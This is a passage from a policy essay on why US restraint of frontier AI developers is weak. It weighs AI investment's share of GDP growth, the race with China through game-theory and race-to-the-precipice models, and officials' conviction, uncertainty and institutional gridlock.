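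The United States reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives official figures for investment in information-processing equipment and software. This investment made up about 4% of GDP and grew at an annual rate of 19.7% in the second quarter of 2025, so it contributed about 0.04 × 19.7, or 0.8 percentage points, to total growth of 3.8%. In the first quarter it grew at a rate of 36.1% and added about 1.4 points, although GDP as a whole shrank.

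Much of this equipment comes from abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Asian companies manufacture most advanced chips, and many of the servers arrive from Mexico and Vietnam. When an American company buys $4 million of imported servers, investment rises by $4 million, imports rise by $4 million, and GDP stays the same. Statisticians subtract imports to remove foreign output already counted in investment, not because imports harm the economy.

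Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting technology imports reduced the contribution to almost 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2025, when computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236%, and to 0.6 points in the second. The gap between the figures with and without imports is even larger in official data for the whole of 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment added 0.37 points to growth that year, up from 0.09 in 2024, according to *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* in FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Final sales of computers, which exclude imported machines, added 0.01 points.

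### Estimates from 92% to almost zero

The most quoted estimate is by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

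Furman's arithmetic is sound, but the categories include equipment that has little to do with AI, such as photocopiers and medical instruments, and the calculation does not subtract imports. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) also shows revised growth of 0.1% and 4% for the first two quarters of 2025, an average of about 2% instead of 1.6%. If the contribution of equipment and software stayed the same, their share of growth would now be closer to 70%.

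Other estimates were much lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics credited AI with half a percentage point of growth in the same six months, when official growth was 1.1%. For the whole of 2025, the analyst Joseph Politano attributed 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth to AI investment, according to Tom's Hardware, and the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put the boost at basically zero.

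The lowest figures may be too low. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may misclassify some AI servers as supplies that companies use up, which would exclude them from investment. The figures can also miss income that American chip designers earn from production abroad. When the economists measured what technology industries produced instead of what companies spent on equipment, these industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. That total includes cloud computing and other services, many of them unrelated to AI.

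AI investment continued to rise in 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sets out the method behind an estimate by Federal Reserve Board staff. The method adds up spending on software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Because households buy some imported computers, it counts only a portion of these imports, based on capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this method, AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, after a deduction of 0.45 points for net computer imports.

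James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) that AI supplied about a third of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Computers and software supplied 44% of growth before imports were subtracted. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips, and adding data-centre construction, gave 36%. Knightley's final estimate is lower because some of this spending has nothing to do with AI.

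In the third quarter the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. The economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points, and linked the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment added 1.3 points to recent growth, a much higher figure, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

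| Estimate | Period | Share of US growth | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | 92% | Not subtracted |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | About 20% | Subtracted |
| Politano, in Tom's Hardware | 2025 | About 9% | Subtracted |
| Soto and colleagues, figures in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | About 35% | Partly subtracted |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | About a third | Subtracted |
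| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Subtracted |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Chinn subtracts imported semiconductors as well as computers, and leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which the Federal Reserve economists include. Figures for a single quarter can also be misleading, because companies may import equipment ahead of a tariff and install it months later. Knightley's figure covers a full year and is probably the best guide to 2026. A third of growth is still a large share for spending that makes up 4% or 5% of the economy.

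### Why a share of growth is not the cost of regulation

Even if AI investment supplies a third of American growth, a rule on AI developers would not necessarily put that much growth at risk. The newsletter Platypus Economics attributes more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters to AI spending, but notes that this is an accounting split, not an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

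The AI boom takes workers, money and electricity from other uses. Furman guessed that without it, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced about half as much growth elsewhere as the boom did. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers because data centres have hired them. Investment in homes fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centres for squeezing out home building.

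In February 2026, Pantheon calculated that American companies' investment in equipment would be shrinking without AI, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. This seems to show deep dependence, with AI holding up a weak economy, but the same displacement could mean that AI is one of the causes of the weakness elsewhere. Knightley leans towards the second explanation, that technology spending "cannibalised" other business investment, which fell year on year for six quarters in a row.

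A rule would also affect only the investment it deters. If a rule led companies to cancel 5% of AI investment, and that investment made up 4.5% of GDP, spending would fall by about 0.23% of GDP. If half the cancelled equipment would have come from abroad, American output would fall by about 0.11%. If other industries then used half the freed workers and money, the loss would be about 0.06% of GDP. These percentages are invented, but reasonable alternatives would also give a result far below a third of growth.

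Growth figures can also exaggerate dependence because investment's contribution to growth depends on how much it rises, not on how large it is. If companies kept their AI spending at today's level for a year, it would add nothing to growth, even though they would still be spending hundreds of billions of dollars. With AI investment at 4% of GDP, a 10% fall would subtract 0.4 percentage points from growth, before accounting for lower imports. A government that relies on this investment for growth therefore needs it to rise every year, which no regulatory policy can guarantee.

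### Spending plans, share prices and local interests

Large technology companies have rapidly increased their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Carpinelli and colleagues counted $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon also owns warehouses, for example, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

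By late October, those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, some of it on leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). A company that has signed a long lease must pay whether or not a state requires an audit, so a new rule should have little effect on this part of its spending. But it also needs years of revenue to cover the payments, which gives it more reason to oppose anything that might delay a product.

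Debt could spread that interest to other companies. The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means that they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Such a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. The more it borrows, the more its lenders have to lose if AI revenue disappoints. Officials might then worry about the health of banks and funds as well as about growth.

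Share prices may matter as much as construction. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the summer of 2026, the Nasdaq share index rose by 130% and American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. On the $33 trillion increase, that comes to roughly $500 billion over the period, or $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP). The estimate is generous because it attributes the whole increase to AI, and the assets belong mostly to the well-off, with the richest fifth of households by income holding 72% of the country's wealth.

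Chinn's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), on Econbrowser, cites research that attributes about half of the growth in consumption in 2025 to higher wealth. Chinn calculates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth only kept pace with inflation in 2026. This wealth effect fits Block's theory well because share prices can react to a proposed rule within minutes, long before any company cancels a data centre. Share prices can also fall for other reasons, as those of AI companies did in the autumn of 2026.

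Competition for investment constrains US states more than the federal government, because a company can move a planned data centre to another state more easily than out of the country. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, an example of the inducements that Lindblom described. A governor who has given up that revenue then needs the data centres and jobs to justify the exemption.

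Those jobs come mostly during construction, since a finished data centre needs few staff. A governor who wants to keep them therefore needs a steady supply of new projects. Spending on data-centre buildings was running at about $41 billion a year in July 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), less than 5% of private construction spending outside housing. But Knightley found that by mid-2026 data centres and power generation were the only parts of construction still growing, so they had more political value than their size suggests.

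### Would a safety rule reduce investment?

Economic dependence can explain weak restraint only if officials believe that restraining developers would reduce investment. President Trump made this argument publicly in November 2025. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". In December he issued an order against state AI laws.

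The post shows that the growth argument has reached the top of the government. It doesn't show that the argument decided the policy, because a president who opposed regulation for other reasons would also find it useful. The timing is another reason to doubt that it did. When Trump revoked the federal reporting duty on 20 January 2025, he may have expected a boom, but the economy did not yet depend on one. Information-processing equipment had added less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth over the previous year.

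The same administration has taken greater risks with AI investment than an audit law would pose. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models offline. Its polysilicon tariff covers wafers, the thin slices of silicon that manufacturers make into chips, and so could raise the cost of computing equipment. Officials who put AI investment above everything else would probably have done neither. In the quarter after the order against Anthropic, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. An 18-day restriction on one company is a small test, but it gives no sign that stopping a release deters investment in data centres in general.

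Audits would cost a developer little compared with this spending. Even $20 million a year, which is a guess on the high side, would be about 0.014% of Meta's maximum planned capital expenditure for 2026. Computer investment continued to grow rapidly after California's disclosure and incident-reporting duties took effect in January 2026. Moving a data centre to Texas would not free a developer from these duties, because they depend on the model it develops, not on where its servers are.

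Conditions on release could have a larger effect, depending on the length and certainty of the delay. If a regulator held back a new model for three months, the data centres built for it could run existing models in the meantime, as long as demand for computing exceeded supply. Writing in January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues found that it did. A rack of 72 advanced chips cost about $4.5 million to install and rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so an owner had little reason to leave it idle.

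An open-ended government power to refuse release could discourage investment in data centres. Companies build them partly for models that do not exist yet, and a real chance that the government would never allow those models to be released would lower the revenue that investors expect. A halt to all training of larger models would remove one of the main uses of new chips. Economic dependence is therefore a plausible explanation for why there is no licensing or power to halt development. It does not explain well why Congress has also not required audits and incident reports, since these would hardly affect construction.

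Defenders of the theory can reply that officials act on fear rather than careful estimates. Block describes business confidence as crude, and investors might treat even a cheap audit law as a sign that stricter rules would follow. An official who expects this could hold back for that reason alone. But somebody has to persuade the official that an audit threatens a data centre, and AI companies have the motive and the staff to do it. OpenAI's warning that S.B. 1047 could drive companies out of California was such an argument. When lobbyists create the fear, economic dependence and organised money together explain the official's inaction.

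A purer case of economic dependence would be an official who dropped a safety proposal for fear of losing investment, without hearing from any company. Such cases are hard to find even if they are common, because an official who quietly abandons a proposal leaves no bill or vote behind. Limits on construction, including data-centre ballot measures, are a clearer test because they directly threaten investment.

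## The explanation from rivalry with China

A government could accept some loss of investment for the sake of safety and still refuse to slow its AI developers, because it fears that restraint would give China a decisive lead. This race argument can persuade people who care little about share prices, and it can make even an inexpensive rule look reckless if the rule delays AI development.

### The argument as its holders make it

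At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States was the leader in AI and planned to stay there. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he added in the speech, which The Journal covered. He also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

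America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published five months later, argues that the lead matters because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. But the plan also directs a government testing centre to examine frontier models for national security risks, so the White House did not regard all scrutiny as a handicap.

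The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to copy European regulation. All four witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, came from companies that build AI or supply the computing for it.

Others hold the argument on security grounds and have nothing to sell. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. One of its members advised the head of the software company Palantir,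 but the commission itself has no products or shareholders. Belief in the race does not by itself rule out restraint, since the administration Sullivan served also made developers report their training runs and safety tests.

In September 2026, President Trump cited rivalry with China in opposing a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. Hakeem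 Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted action to slow development.

Trump then hardened his position. He denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), and by 26 September he was comparing warnings about AI to "hoaxes". He said the people who wanted restraints on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

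### Why each side might race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what the race argument assumes. In the simplest version, the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives three possible ways the United States could rank the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). These ordinal payoffs don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. China's rankings would be the same with the countries swapped.

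| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US races, China holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The US holds back, China races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

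In the assurance game, each country would hold back if it were sure the other would too. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back. If the numbers measured the size of the payoffs rather than just their rank, the United States would hold back whenever it thought China more likely than not to do so.

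The two games differ in whether a country would rather win alone or stop together with its rival. An official who expects the winner to control its most powerful system will want to win, but one who fears that nobody could control such a system gains little from building it first. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, hopes that Chinese developers will see the same problem, in which case some "mutual slowing" should be easy to arrange. He is in effect describing an assurance game. The more seriously both governments take the unsolved problem of alignment, the less either has to gain by cheating.

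Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise, for example by inspecting large data centres. In an assurance game this can be enough to restore restraint, since neither side wants to race once it knows the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating, because each country prefers to race even when it is certain of its rival's restraint.

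One possible penalty is a return to racing. Suppose the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With the ranks again treated as amounts, a country gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Frequent inspections help because they shorten the rounds, which gives a cheater less time to benefit. But the penalty fails if a single undetected sprint could produce a permanent advantage, because the other side would have no chance to retaliate. Verification is therefore less useful to officials the more decisive they believe the lead to be.

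Trump's statements fit neither game well. When asked about cooperating with China, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He sees little danger in racing and expects to win, so he would presumably prefer a race that the United States is winning to a joint slowdown. Game theorists call this order of preferences "deadlock". No inspection scheme can persuade a government with these preferences to slow down, because it doesn't want mutual restraint.

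Even so, the two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

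The talks could build some of the trust that an assurance game requires, but they provide no verification that would let either government detect a secret training run. An alert reveals only what its sender chooses to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

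### More racers and closer races

Besides choosing whether to race or stop, real developers can choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s.

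The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ, the value of a risky victory, exceeds (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can prevent it by choosing

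s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead doubles or the enmity halves, the chance falls to 40%. These inputs are invented, but the direction of the effect matters for the race argument. A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, so a country that is ahead "by a lot" has more room for safety rules.

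Adding teams to the race increases the danger because it shrinks the average lead of the first team over the second. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the chance of disaster, which surprised the three researchers. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, each would choose a safety level of 1/n under the same assumptions, where n is the number of teams. The chance of disaster would then be 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Both figures are lower than when everyone knows every team's capability, because teams that know they are in a close race cut their precautions the most.

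The model concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities and contains no promises, so this result doesn't count against verifying that a rival keeps its promises. But the result suggests that an exchange of test results between Washington and Beijing could do harm if it mainly showed both sides how close their capabilities were.

The model also suggests that the most dangerous race for an American developer may be with other American developers. Every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the leader's closest rival is usually another American company. If a federal rule bound all American developers, only the Chinese developers behind them would gain ground, so the American lead over China roughly measures how much time the United States could spend on safety.

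### How large the lead is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Other comparisons make the lead look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). Both kinds of estimate can be right, because a difference in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. When the best models approach the top of a test, a small difference can represent a long period of work.

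In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains that even estimates in months depend on the method, because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores. If American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December, the Chinese developer is 11 months behind when compared with the January model and five months behind when compared with the July model. A line drawn through the American scores would give a gap of about eight months, and scaling01 prefers this kind of estimate.

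More recent tests don't show that China has caught up. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open models were four months behind closed ones on average. Epoch compared open and closed models rather than countries, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both release open models, so four months is a reasonable lower estimate of China's lag.

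All these comparisons cover models that companies have released or given to testers. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026 shows that an American developer can have a stronger model than its public products, and a Chinese developer might too. The evidence best supports an American lead of roughly half a year, perhaps somewhat more, which is neither negligible nor "a lot".

### What rules would cost, and what the lead would decide

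Most of the rules that American legislators have proposed would use up little of an eight-month lead over China. Disclosure and incident reporting don't require a developer to wait for permission, and an auditor can work while engineers train the next model. The federal government restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026, which is about 7% of that lead, and the restriction affected one company.

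A compulsory review before release would shorten the lead over China more, but the loss need not keep growing. If every new model had to wait three months and developers kept working in the meantime, releases would come three months later but no further apart. An eight-month lead in released models would shrink to five months and stay there. If China ignored a halt to training, however, the lead would shrink by a month for every month the halt lasted, and an eight-month halt would eliminate it.

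Delaying the release of an American model can also slow Chinese developers, because they can learn from the model by training on its outputs once it is available. Vance's complaint about stolen AI even supports one kind of restraint, a rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft. Such a rule would burden companies while defending the American lead.

China also restrains its own developers. Since August 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials use these checks largely to control political content rather than to prevent catastrophes, and the rules do not stop a company from training a model. But Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier while meeting requirements that no American law imposes.

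The race argument is strongest if a lead could become permanent. If advanced AI can do most of the work of improving AI, the first country to build it might pull further ahead every month. Faster progress would also make a fixed lead more valuable, since an eight-month lead would then mean a larger gap in ability. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, depicts American decision-makers who fear that they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, calls the scenario "speculative science fiction".

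History gives some reason to doubt that the leader in AI will win for good. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Followers in AI have so far caught up much sooner. Bessent argues that keeping the technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and the Kimi K3 tests suggest that a few months make a practical difference to hacking ability. This supports using the time to repair software before attackers catch up, but it does not show that the leader's advantage would be permanent.

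Trump says AI will decide which country "wins", which would require it to be extremely powerful, yet he also says its critics are warning of "things that won't happen". Both claims can be true only if AI is powerful enough to settle a contest between great powers and easy enough to control that nobody needs to slow down, and few researchers are that confident about control.

### Whether there is a race at all

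Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has argued for years that talk of an AI race is dangerous. In a 2018 paper, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished the harm this rhetoric can do from the harms of an actual race and of somebody winning one. The rhetoric can make governments suspicious and discourage them from sharing safety research, even if nobody is racing.

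His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* applies this to the United States and China. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China's government was then racing towards superintelligence, and more evidence that it wanted to spread useful AI through its economy. If that is right, American officials have been refusing to slow down for fear of losing a race that China had not joined, and companies that dislike regulation have gained from the mistake.

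China's later conduct supports both sides. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption, not for building the most powerful model. But the next month, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba named superintelligence as the company's eventual goal. In November 2026, Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind also benefits when the country ahead slows down.

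American politicians use the race with China to justify very different policies, which gives the critics another reason for suspicion. The Texas Tribune reported that Jessica Steinmann, a Republican congressional candidate, promised to cut regulation to secure dominance over China. Colin Allred, a Democrat supported by a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, wanted to win the race with export controls while leaving state AI laws in place. Since both candidates wanted to win the race, something else must explain why they reached opposite conclusions about regulation.

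Belief in the race can still constrain officials, even if it is mistaken. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a government that expects its rival to race should race as well. Acting on that expectation, even a mistaken one, gives the rival a reason to respond in kind. American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

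The events of September 2026 are some evidence that officials believe the race argument themselves and are not just repeating what the industry tells them. Trump and Johnson kept making the argument after Amodei, Altman and Musk, who were among the people most likely to benefit from it, had stopped pressing it and asked for a slower pace. The evidence is limited because not all investors had changed sides. David Sacks, the investor and White House adviser, told the developers that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Trump also has a personal motive since, as Basu observed, he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

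Someone who sincerely believes the US is in an AI race with China has good reason to resist a halt and some reason to resist licensing. But they have little reason to oppose audits or incident reports, which take almost no time, and they should want rules against theft. Rivalry with China alone therefore can't explain why Congress hasn't required even audits.

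## The rival view: conviction, uncertainty and divided government

Audits and incident reports would barely affect data-centre construction or America's lead over China. Industry money could explain why Congress has not required them, but it could also be secondary to other causes. Officials may think that early rules do harm, or they may have seen too little damage to justify a law. Congress may be unable to agree on a law, and agencies may be unable to enforce one. If these are the main causes, restraint would still be weak even if AI companies stopped all their lobbying and donations.

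### Officials who think early rules do harm

In September 2023 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, urged his colleagues to "pause before we regulate". In his statement, which appears in the committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he argued that Congress knew too little about AI to do more good than harm. He said that laws on credit reports and civil rights already covered many uses of AI, and that earlier panics about cars and typewriters had come to little. He called licensing "extremely onerous".

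Cruz's model is the light regulation of the internet in the United States in the 1990s. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he notes that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. He credits technology and shale drilling. The comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the American population has also grown much faster and shale has nothing to do with internet rules. Even so, a politician could find it persuasive without any influence from donors.

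Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a similar lesson in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He argues that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw the online marketplaces and small businesses that the internet would make possible, so strict early rules could have prevented them without anyone noticing the loss. Londoño still sees a role for government. He supports the voluntary agreements under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, examines models before release, but he criticised the Trump administration for considering tighter control after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

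David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until early 2026, doubts that the danger is real. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that catastrophe was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction" and that chatbots were like "a better web search", with no objectives of their own (Hewitt (2025), in *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*). He also argued that if 50 states copied California's reporting law, S.B. 53, large companies would cope but start-ups would get "tangled up". The objection is weak against S.B. 53 itself, because the law's revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the burden.

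Sacks also described a "philosophical objection" to making companies get federal permission to release a model, in a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. By August he was warning that even a self-regulatory body for AI could be a "Trojan horse" for compulsory rules, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

Unlike the China argument, this conviction can explain opposition to audits. In a statement that Cruz submitted with his own in 2023, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that some AI systems change every week, so many audits would be obsolete before auditors finished them. This is a serious objection to audits that a model must pass before release, but a weaker one to the Illinois kind, which does not delay any model. In its statement at the same hearing, Cato even accepted rules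 against harms "highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". Someone who shares Cato's principles can therefore support frontier safety rules if they think the danger is great enough.

### Harms that were still forecasts

Before 2026, people who wanted rules for frontier AI were asking legislators to act against disasters that had not happened. Officials could sincerely disagree about such rules because they estimated a small probability differently. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a disaster costing $200 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of that disaster is above 0.5% a year. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject the rule and one who puts it at 2% should support it, and there is no record of past disasters to show which of them is right.

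Legislatures usually act once they can see victims. Congress began considering a stronger drug law in 1933 but did not pass it until 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. The law made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Cruz, who wrote it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, calls it the only modern law regulating AI. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Many of the victims were teenage girls, and legislators could see the harm without relying on a forecast.

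The drug law also fits the organised-money explanation. Manufacturers had fought the earlier bills, and the deaths made the subject too prominent for quiet lobbying to work. Visible harm both gives legislators evidence and makes voters pay attention, so one cannot tell from a law passed after a disaster which of the two had been missing.

How officials respond to new evidence is more informative. After Mythos appeared, some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", as Londoño complained. Their change of mind suggests that a lack of evidence had been holding them back. Sacks also changed his description of the technology, saying in June 2026 that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon" and that he was "open to evidence", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. But he still opposed an FDA for AI and did not say what evidence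 would persuade him. His objection in principle, or his concern about China, seems to matter more to him than the forecasts.

Waiting for evidence is sensible if small accidents come before large ones, because a government can learn from the small ones. It is a poor policy if the first serious failure is irreversible, as people who fear a loss of control over AI expect.

### Laws on any subject are hard to pass

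The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto can stop a popular proposal even if everyone votes sincerely. Suppose AI rules run from 0 (none) to 10 (a halt), current law is at 1, and everyone prefers the option closest to their own ideal. If most members of Congress want 6 and the president wants 1, the president will veto any stricter bill. Congress can override the veto only if two-thirds of each chamber prefer the bill to current law.

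Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Senator Jerry Moran, a Republican, lamented this at a 2025 hearing on AI, according to the privacy association IAPP. The example is imperfect because technology companies lobby on privacy too. Immigration is a better example because it shows that Congress can fail to pass a law that business wants. In 2013 a broad immigration bill supported by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, passed the Senate by 68 votes to 32, but the House never voted on it.

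In AI, too, the companies and investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws had not won a federal statute by December 2026. Sacks himself told Hewitt that Trump's order against those laws was only a "roadmap" to preemption. Institutional difficulty explains this failure well, but the money explanation also predicts that companies will find it easier to block laws than to get them passed.

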